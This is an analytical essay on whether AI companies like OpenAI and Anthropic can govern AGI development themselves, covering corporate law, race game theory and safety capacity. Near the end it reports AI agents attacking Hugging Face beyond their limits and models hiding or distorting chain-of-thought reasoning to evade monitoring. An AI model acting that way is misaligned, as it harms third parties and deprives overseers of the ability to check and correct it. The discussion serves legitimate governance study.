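# Whether AI developers can handle artificial general intelligence responsibly: company governance and the limits of self-regulation

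## What responsible handling of AGI would ask of a company

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies say they aim to build it, and some also say they have set up their governance to put safety and the public interest before profit. Self-regulation means that a company sets and enforces its own rules, with no outside body able to compel compliance. Judging whether it can work for AGI requires knowing what responsible handling involves and who in a company has the power to decide on it.

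### A goal that people define differently

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), by Dragan, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defined it without reference to economic value, as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposed a score that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, using tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Much stronger models have come out since. Some people doubt that tests of this sort can settle anything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts François Chollet's objection that a benchmark measures skill, which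 a developer can produce with enough training data.

Companies have meanwhile come to use the term AGI more loosely. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI is now a marketing term. That may be too harsh, but with a term this loose, a duty that begins when AGI arrives would begin whenever the company chose to say so. A binding duty has to depend on something people can measure, such as whether a model can break into a computer network.

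*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI. It also counted Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research. A company's research is a more useful criterion than its stated goals, since a model carries the same risks whatever its maker says about its ambitions. "Developer" therefore means here any company that trains the most capable general models, including Elon Musk's xAI.

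### The work involved

Responsible handling starts with measuring what a model can do, including things nobody set out to teach it, because a company's other decisions about the model depend on the results. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, tests for abilities such as manipulation or help with an attack, and hire red teams, people who try to make the model misbehave. There is no agreed best measure. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises an essay of 30 November 2026 in which OpenAI favoured perplexity, roughly a measure of how well a model predicts text, used alongside other evaluations.

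The results of risk assessments inform decisions about whether to train a model, whether to release it and to whom. A developer's own staff use a model before any customer does, for instance to write code, and it can do damage then too, though release gets most of the attention. A company that assesses risk only before release may therefore do so too late to cover internal use.

A responsible company must also protect its models from theft and keep dangerous ones inside their test environments. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Schuett and colleagues asked experts whether a developer's security should grow with its models until it matches or exceeds that of an intelligence agency.

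Accidents will happen anyway, so a developer needs people who watch its systems closely enough to notice them, and it needs to report them routinely, including near misses. Companies have an obvious reason to keep quiet, because a risk they have identified and disclosed can be used as evidence against them in court, as participants pointed out in a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside their survey.

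Stopping is harder still. Most developers now publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and these rules matter most when following them hurts the company. OpenAI wrote in the same November essay that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers hold to comparable standards. Under an older and stranger rule in its Charter, OpenAI undertakes to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, and OpenAI itself would make that forecast about its rival.

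The last task is to share gains and harms fairly. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* treated the distribution of benefits and access as questions for a global conversation. Its *Built for broad benefit* says the company wants to spread the benefits as widely as possible and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, governments or individuals. Neither statement includes a quantity that anyone could check. This is the one task at which a company can fail for years without any identifiable moment of failure.

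### What experts agreed on in 2023

Most of these tasks appear in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They ran it between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, so it records early opinion. They invited 92 experts from developers, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

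They agreed with nearly everything. On the average statement 85.2% agreed at least somewhat, and on seven statements 98% did:

- assess risks before deployment
- test for dangerous capabilities
- commission third-party audits of models
- commission external red teams
- restrict how people can use powerful models
- monitor deployed systems and their uses
- review research for potential harms before publishing it

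Risk assessment and dangerous-capability tests had the highest average scores, both 1.9. Pausing development when "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" appear got 1.6.

The practices at the bottom of the ranking included notifying other developers before a release (0.4), avoiding big jumps in capability (0.6), letting rivals' researchers scrutinise a model (0.7), and notifying a government or the people whom a model would harm (0.9 each). Respondents favoured work that a company does itself or pays for over warning outsiders in advance, but reporting accidents to governments and other developers afterwards scored 1.7. The respondents who worked for developers, about half of the total, gave advance notice to a government a score of 0.5, compared with 1.5 from academics, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

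The survey's results should be read with some caution, because the researchers chose whom to invite and suspected that abstract wording had raised the level of agreement. They seem right about the wording, since it is easy to favour a pause at "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities when nobody has to name the threshold, the date or the person who gives the order. Support for internal structures was decent but not overwhelming, at 1.4 for a board committee on risk, 1.4 for a chief risk officer and 1.3 for an internal audit team. In 2023 the researchers found no public sign that any of the developers had these. None of the 50 statements concerned who should receive the gains from AGI. Several respondents, asked what the list had missed, raised the balance between profit and benefit to society, and striking that balance requires someone in the company with the authority to give up profit.

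### Who decides in an ordinary company

Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive to run the business, including its research laboratories. Most large American companies have moved to electing every director every year. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, this makes them more responsive to what shareholders want on matters such as executive pay and strategy.

Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain this duty in Delaware, whose company law governs OpenAI and Anthropic. Directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders, who receive what is left after the company has paid everyone else. Directors may consider other people's interests "only instrumentally", as a means to that end.

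Suppose the head of safety at such a company asks for three more months of testing. The directors may well agree, and they can defend the delay because a disaster would bring lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators. But they cannot openly accept a lower long-term value in order to make strangers safer. Their duty narrows further in a sale of control, when the *Revlon* doctrine, from a 1986 Delaware case, requires them to pursue the best value reasonably available for stockholders.

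In practice, courts leave most business decisions alone, so a board has more discretion than the doctrine suggests. Shareholder votes are probably the tighter constraint, since shareholders who think the board is too cautious can elect a different one.

### Changing who chooses, or what they may aim at

Some developers have changed this chain of authority. Under nonprofit control, a charity, rather than the shareholders, chooses the company's board, and the charity's own directors owe their loyalty to its purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the for-profit OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, although the foundation held only 26% of the equity when this structure took effect in October 2025.

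Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves; they would have to act through the directors they elect, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes.

The Foundation and the Trust are both mission guardians, bodies that have no normal financial stake in a company but can overrule its investors to protect its stated purpose. The Foundation fits this definition less well than the Trust because it owns ordinary stock, worth about $130 billion at the restructuring.

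OpenAI Group and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form Delaware introduced in 2013. It changes what directors may aim for but not who chooses them. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit company that names one or more public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. OpenAI describes its own PBC as "required to advance its stated mission", which is a generous reading, because the law requires directors to balance these interests and lets them decide how much weight to give each.

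The duty is very easy to satisfy. A director meets it by being informed, having no conflict of interest and not deciding something "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning the company's stock does not in itself count as a conflict over the balancing. Unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, directors who have no conflict but fail to balance have not, for that reason alone, acted disloyally or in bad faith, so a company can shield them from paying damages.

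The first Delaware decision on these duties came on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a student lender and PBC, was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors approved a rescue that would let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, saying that the committee had not tested the market properly. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court held that PBC directors have no *Revlon* duty to put stockholders' value above everything else, and dismissed the claims because the committee had been informed and disinterested.

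This protection would let a developer's board turn down the highest bidder on safety grounds and expect to win in court. But the plaintiffs in the MPower case were complaining about money. The same protection would presumably also cover a board that had no conflict of interest, studied a model's risks, and released the model early for the revenue.

Few people could challenge such a board. Under the statute, a director has no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit, so the public cannot sue over the balance. The PBC form also gives no legal force to the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" in OpenAI's Charter, so any force it has must come from the nonprofit. Stockholders can sue, but only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares. According to Open Casebook, the equivalent rule for ordinary companies sets no minimum holding for a suit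 on the company's behalf. The Foundation's 26% stake, valued at $130 billion, implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, so stockholders would have needed about $10 billion in shares to sue.

Once a public benefit corporation is listed on a stock market, plaintiffs need to own only 2% of its shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports for Anthropic's planned listing, the minimum stake would fall from $30 billion to $2 million. The plaintiffs would still have to be stockholders, and stockholders seldom sue a company for putting too much weight on profit.

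PBC status also doesn't guarantee that outsiders learn anything. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, measured against standards its own board has adopted. It must publish the report or obtain third-party certification only if its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

### Four tests

A company can therefore have an admirable purpose and a mission guardian with strong formal powers, and still release a model it should have held back. Four questions help show where a governance arrangement would fail. If a company has no mission guardian, the questions apply to whoever could say no, usually the ordinary board or the chief executive.

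1. Does the guardian know in time? Directors and trustees work part-time and depend on what managers tell them. A guardian who first hears about a dangerous test result after the launch had no decision to make.
2. Can it act? It needs a legal power that fits the problem, and the staff and expertise to use that power within days. The right to elect directors is a slow way to stop a release planned for Thursday.
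3. Does its decision stick? Investors can threaten to withhold money and employees can threaten to leave, while managers may simply work around an order or get the rules rewritten. The test is whether the decision still stands some weeks later, when everyone who lost by it has had time to respond.
4. Can outsiders check? Someone whom the company neither pays nor appoints should be able to see enough evidence to tell whether the guardian knew, acted and prevailed. Without that, a guardian that never had cause to intervene looks exactly like one that never looked.

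## The case that developers can govern themselves

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. It matters which safeguards they choose, how they test them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view that building AI is like a throw of the dice, with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a company that chooses well can make everyone safer, and the case for self-regulation consists of reasons to expect that companies will choose well.

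Anthropic's founders made their version of this case to investors when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Their letter at the front of the prospectus names four kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, authoritarian abuse and economic disruption. They tell buyers that everyone who owns the stock "becomes part of that effort" to steer the technology, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). The company is more guarded elsewhere in the prospectus. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in 318 pages and warns that Anthropic cannot assure anyone it will achieve that purpose.

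Five arguments recur in what the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI have written and said. The founders seldom set these arguments out step by step, so the premises given here are a reconstruction.

### Knowledge

The decision to release a model should depend on what the model can do, and before release only the developer has trained, run and tested it. So the developer should make the decision.

Anthropic's handling of its model Mythos Preview is the strongest example for this argument. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), in April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected organisations, for cybersecurity work, because of its capabilities. An outside body without access to the model could hardly have ordered that restriction, since it would not have known there was anything to restrict.

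The argument depends on developers' tests finding dangerous abilities in time, and Anthropic doesn't promise that its tests will. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) points out that the company warned investors it may discover some abilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw or retrain the model. A defender of self-regulation can reply that outsiders would have found even fewer of these abilities.

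That reply holds only as long as developers deny outsiders the access their employees have. In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators that same access, so that they could report incidents and examine models during training. If this works, outsiders could learn what only developers know now. A drug company also knows its drug better than anyone else does, and regulators deal with this by making it hand over the trial data. Developers' knowledge is a strong reason to consult them, but a much weaker reason to let them make the final decision.

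### Speed

Models change within months, and the rules for them have to keep up. A company can rewrite its safety framework in weeks, while a legislature takes years and may misjudge the technology. So companies should write the detailed rules.

In January, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that regulations often backfire, especially when a technology is changing fast, so governments should begin with limited rules while they learn whether the evidence supports stronger ones. California's experience gives him some support. Its governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a weaker one, SB 53, took effect only in 2026. Meanwhile, Anthropic now develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year ago, according to an evaluation by the nonprofit METR described in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*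 (2026).

But governments can also act quickly without passing a statute. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration stepped in twice to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports. Axios calls these interventions improvised, and they may have been clumsy.

More awkwardly, a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* recounts how Anthropic, in February 2026, removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. A defender would say that early rules contain mistakes that a company must be free to correct. That is fair, but someone has to be able to tell a correction from a retreat. The speed argument works only if the person who approves a change is free of the commercial pressure that may have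 prompted it.

### Presence

Powerful AI will arrive whatever any one company does. The companies leading its development will shape how it arrives, and careful companies should stay in the lead because they will do less damage in that position than careless ones.

In the constitution it wrote for its model Claude, Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also defends building AI, arguing that if companies like his hold back, people will lose its benefits or authoritarian powers will get it instead.

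For the bet to succeed, Anthropic must be more careful than its rivals, and its presence must not speed up the race much. The second condition looks doubtful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Amodei's company is winning it.

The argument also seems to justify any speed that keeps a company in front. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read Amodei's January essay as a commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints from another critic, Nathan Calvin, including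 his objection to Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei answers that a leading company can change how the others behave. If a careful company succeeds commercially, he argues, its rivals will have to compete on safety too, which he calls a "race to the top". He can point to at least one example. After he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, but it seems unlikely that Altman would have responded like this to a company that was far behind. A leader can also press for laws that bind careless companies, which would be harder for a company that had withdrawn from the field.

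Neither answer specifies when a leader should stop. OpenAI's Charter at least describes a situation in which the company would stop competing and help a careful rival. In thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised, without that condition, that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. That promise will conflict with the presence argument once gaining that confidence takes longer than rivals are willing to wait.

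Amodei also compared the company's pace to driving, telling CNBC that AI had raised its possible speed from 60 miles an hour to 200, and that it might choose 90. By his figures, the cautious choice would still be 50% faster than before.

### Insulation

People who profit from an early release will tend to favour it. But a company can legally give control to people who wouldn't profit from an early release. A company that does this can therefore delay a release when it should.

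The founders chose unusual structures for this reason. TIME recounted in 2024 that Altman helped design a board with no duty to increase profits, so that OpenAI could build powerful AI away from market pressures. Anthropic's founders ignored venture capitalists' usual advice to innovate on the product and leave the structure of the business alone. Amodei told TIME that markets handle many things well but fail to account for risks to others, such as AI systems acting autonomously and threats to national security.

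Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, gave a more practical reason. He said a developer gains commercially from each extra week with the best model on the market, but its safety researchers become more confident the longer they test. He didn't want anyone to pressure Anthropic into launching a model it wasn't sure about. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company also set up the Trust because it did not think public benefit status was enough for what lay ahead.

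The argument succeeds only if the people in control have little to gain from rushing and keep their power when they use it against people who would gain from it. Anthropic's listing made both conditions harder to meet. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trustees do not choose. Anthropic told investors that the founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

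These stewards are also very rich shareholders. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, according to an NPR article, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which is a serious answer to accusations of greed, but each would still have more than $4 billion left. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders to make them move faster, but the founders, unlike the trustees, still have a personal reason to care about the share price.

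Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees. The founders' defenders can reply that control by seven people with a long commitment to the mission is safer than control by the stock market, and that investors have had fair warning. The prospectus does say the structure may lead to decisions against investors' financial interests. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on trust in the founders' character, whereas the original argument relied on the trustees having nothing to gain.

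### Interest

Business customers want models they can rely on, and talented researchers want to work for a careful company. Accidents drive both away, so a developer that wants revenue has good reason to be safe, and its own rules will seldom conflict with its financial interests.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing". An insurer such as AIG or a drugmaker such as Bristol Myers Squibb, both featured in Anthropic's video for investors, could lose a lot from an unreliable model. Some researchers also change employers over safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

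But customers mostly reward safety that protects them. If a model helps a stranger attack a third party, an insurer that uses the same model to process claims may never notice. Amodei said markets miss such harms to others, and he gave them as a reason for changing the company's structure. The argument from self-interest can succeed only if these harms lead to lawsuits, lost customers or departing staff soon enough to affect the developer's decision before release.

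Amodei's defence of Anthropic shows how often safety and revenue have diverged. In an October 2026 reply to Calvin, he listed choices such as delaying Mythos, filtering requests about biology very strictly, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the Department of War. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices came at a substantial cost, though he thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons. In the clash with the department, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the company says its refusal has cost it revenue.

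A list like this is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money, but it weakens the claim that safety is profitable. Defenders of that claim can reply that safety and profit largely agree, so a successful company can afford the exceptions. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier, so it could evidently afford these. Holding back its best model for six months while a rival sold something better would cost it much more.

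### Sufficient, or a stopgap

Someone who accepts all five arguments could conclude that AI needs no new law. A more modest position is that companies must govern themselves because the law is not ready, and should stop relying on their own rules once it is. Most heads of the leading developers now publicly take the more modest position.

Anthropic's own stance has moved in that direction. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed SB 53 in 2025. In his January 2026 essay Amodei called voluntary action by companies an obvious step, and said that government action binding everyone would also be necessary "to some extent". By the summer he was asking for much more, and so were two of his rivals. Axios describes their proposals as the first time that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed in writing that the most advanced models need regulation. All three wanted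 outsiders to test such models before release, but they disagreed about who should have the final say:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body under federal oversight that the industry would fund, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of entering the market.
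- Altman wanted an international forum under American leadership to certify countries and companies, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Hassabis's body would at first be close to self-regulation, because no company would have to submit a model to it. Amodei's agency would end self-regulation over releases, at least on paper. His November essay sets out principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily towards them in the meantime. Elon Musk, who has been less specific, endorsed Amodei's September call to slow development, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public.

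A company risks little by calling for regulation until somebody drafts a bill. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, calls the system the big AI companies have proposed "tantamount to self-regulation". Other critics fear rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Mowshowitz's account of a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress lends these worries some support. He thinks the bill contained good provisions, but it would have overridden much state law, and Calvin complained that it set an extremely high bar for the federal government to block a model.

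The companies don't control how long the stopgap has to last, either. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Until Congress creates something like the agency Amodei wants, people who see self-governance as a stopgap depend on it as much as people who think it is sufficient.

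## The case that developers lack the means

In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley (2024) argue that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should start building regulation now. They had tried to make self-governance work from the inside, and recall being cautiously optimistic when they joined the board, McCauley in 2018 and Toner in 2021. Both left after the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days.

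They write that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI, it would have been OpenAI, and that self-governance failed there. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, the nonprofit stayed in charge so that its board could hold the company to its mission.

The failure of OpenAI's board is weak evidence for a general rule. The board may have been poorly designed or made mistakes, and two of its former members have an interest in blaming the incentives instead. To support their conclusion, they need to explain why the profit motive would also undermine a better board. Critics of self-regulation have an explanation, but they often conflate it with two other claims: that developers don't know how to handle AGI safely, however much they want to, and that a private company has no right to decide such matters for everyone else.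 The three claims rest on different evidence and call for different remedies.

### Incentives

Suppose two companies each have a powerful new model ready and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release it now or wait for more safety tests. The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 9 |
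| **A releases** | A gets 9, B gets −1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Company A does better by releasing, whatever B does. It gets 9 instead of 6 if B waits, and 4 instead of −1 if B releases. B faces the same choice, so both release and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when nobody is greedy or careless, because a chief executive who sincerely wants more tests still has to choose between 4 and −1 once she believes her rival will release.

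Now suppose that releasing early carries a penalty, which comes off the company's result.

| Penalty for releasing | Best choice if the rival waits | Best choice if the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Release | Release |
| Between 3 and 5 | Wait | Release |
| Above 5 | Wait | Wait |

With a penalty of 6, a company that releases alone gets 3, less than the 6 it would get if both waited. If both release, each gets −2, less than the −1 it would get by waiting while its rival released. Each company therefore waits without having to trust the other. With a penalty of 4, releasing alone brings 5, so a company that expects its rival to wait will wait too. But if both release, each gets 0, which is still better than −1, so a company that expects its rival to release will release too. A medium-sized penalty therefore works only if each company expects the other to wait.

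The penalty could be a fine, but losing customers or researchers would also work, and people who say that safety is good for business are in effect saying that this penalty is already big enough. Miles Brundage, announcing his departure in October 2024 in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, agreed that commercial incentives encourage safety in some ways. But he thought it irresponsible to rely on them, particularly for risks that are new, ambiguous, spread across many people, or unlikely but enormous. He added that companies assume their rivals will cut corners and have no good way to check whether they do.

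Researchers have formally studied races between AI developers since at least 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, a firm can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to cut theirs, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that all the companies can end up spending less on safety than they would like while their positions in the race barely change. More competitors may make this worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its fixed pool of resources towards speed.

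In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a similar game for two countries. Accelerating improves a country's chance of getting AGI first, but if either country accelerates, both face a more dangerous AGI. Suppose that getting AGI first is worth 10 points more than coming second, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50% to 70%. That increase is worth 20% of 10, or 2 points. If the added danger does less than 2 points of harm to each country, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it does more, holding back together becomes stable, because neither country gains by accelerating alone.

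But racing together is also stable, however large the danger. Once one country has accelerated, both will face the danger anyway, and the other only lowers its own chance of winning by holding back. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in September 2026, saying "We can't pause" because China wouldn't.

People also behave somewhat like this when they play such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Risk appetite alone did not explain the pattern. This is modest support, because the participants weren't directors with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it suggests that replacing reckless managers with cautious ones wouldn't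 remove the problem.

The best reply comes from economists who assume that companies care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a full pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Otherwise there is no danger.

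When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is in a middle range, either racing or restraint can persist, as with the medium-sized penalty above. When it is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms hold back out of self-interest even without a regulator. Restraint is easier to sustain when progress on safety is faster or firms are more patient.

*The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma*, a LessWrong post whose author teaches philosophy, gives a rough estimate of how likely catastrophe must be for mutual restraint to be stable. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance is enough. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A reader of the post objected that someone who expects AI to save them from ageing may value winning far more highly, which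 would raise the threshold. It would be 50% if winning were as good as catastrophe would be bad.

These results suggest that the popular version of the incentive argument is too simple. Companies in a race may still hold back if they share a serious fear of disaster, but only if the disaster would hurt the companies themselves. A model that helped criminals shut down a few hospitals would do terrible harm but could leave both firms in business. Shared fear is therefore least likely to prevent the harms to strangers that markets already handle badly. In the form of restraint Fudenberg and Koh describe, only the leading firm ever holds back alone, and a firm that has fallen behind always races to catch up. They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

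Developers also face each other repeatedly, which gives them another reason to hold back. Suppose companies A and B play the first game over and over, without any penalty, and each punishes an early release by releasing in every later round. A company that breaks the truce gains 3 once and loses 2 in each later round. Waiting is worthwhile if each round has at least a 60% chance of being followed by another. AGI could undermine this arrangement, because in the repeated game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, its arrival ends the contest. A company that expects to win soon would therefore have little reason to fear retaliation.

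### Capacity

Even a well-intentioned company under no competitive pressure might fail to handle AGI responsibly, because it could lack the staff, information, plans and time that the work requires.

Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, and his last job there was advising its executives and board on their readiness for AGI. In his October 2024 post, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't ready either. By "ready" he meant able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute his assessment.

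He distinguished being ready from being on track to be ready in time, which he said depended on companies' safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He also encouraged people to work at OpenAI. His statement therefore doesn't show that self-regulation must fail. Companies are rarely ready for a product that doesn't exist yet, and a defender can fairly say that OpenAI still had time to prepare.

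OpenAI's safety staff was already shrinking by August 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 of some 30 employees who had worked on AGI safety were left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit. The company also disbanded some of its safety teams. These figures are two years old and cover one company, and a company with enough money can hire replacements fairly quickly.

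A developer can't buy knowledge that nobody has. On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue responsibly scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, and monitoring means checking whether it does.

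Pachocki describes two ways of training a model to behave well, each with a known weakness. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but the model may then behave badly in situations the training did not cover. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits. Developers can also build on good behaviour that the model has already learned from its training text. However, intensive training on difficult goals can weaken that behaviour, and the model may learn to distort its apparently good reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

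Because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in new situations, Pachocki thinks checking is arguably even more important than training. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this text, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. This method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it out.

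Pachocki's warning is unusually good evidence because a chief scientist has little to gain from telling customers that his company can't safely keep going at full speed. He isn't wholly disinterested, since the mandatory safety standards he asks for would also bind OpenAI's rivals. He warns against scaling at maximum speed but doesn't say that developers must stop. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it needs to, so on his account a slower company could still be responsible.

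Hubinger went further that week and answered the question Brundage had left open. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that it and others "do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) and are not clearly on track to solve it.

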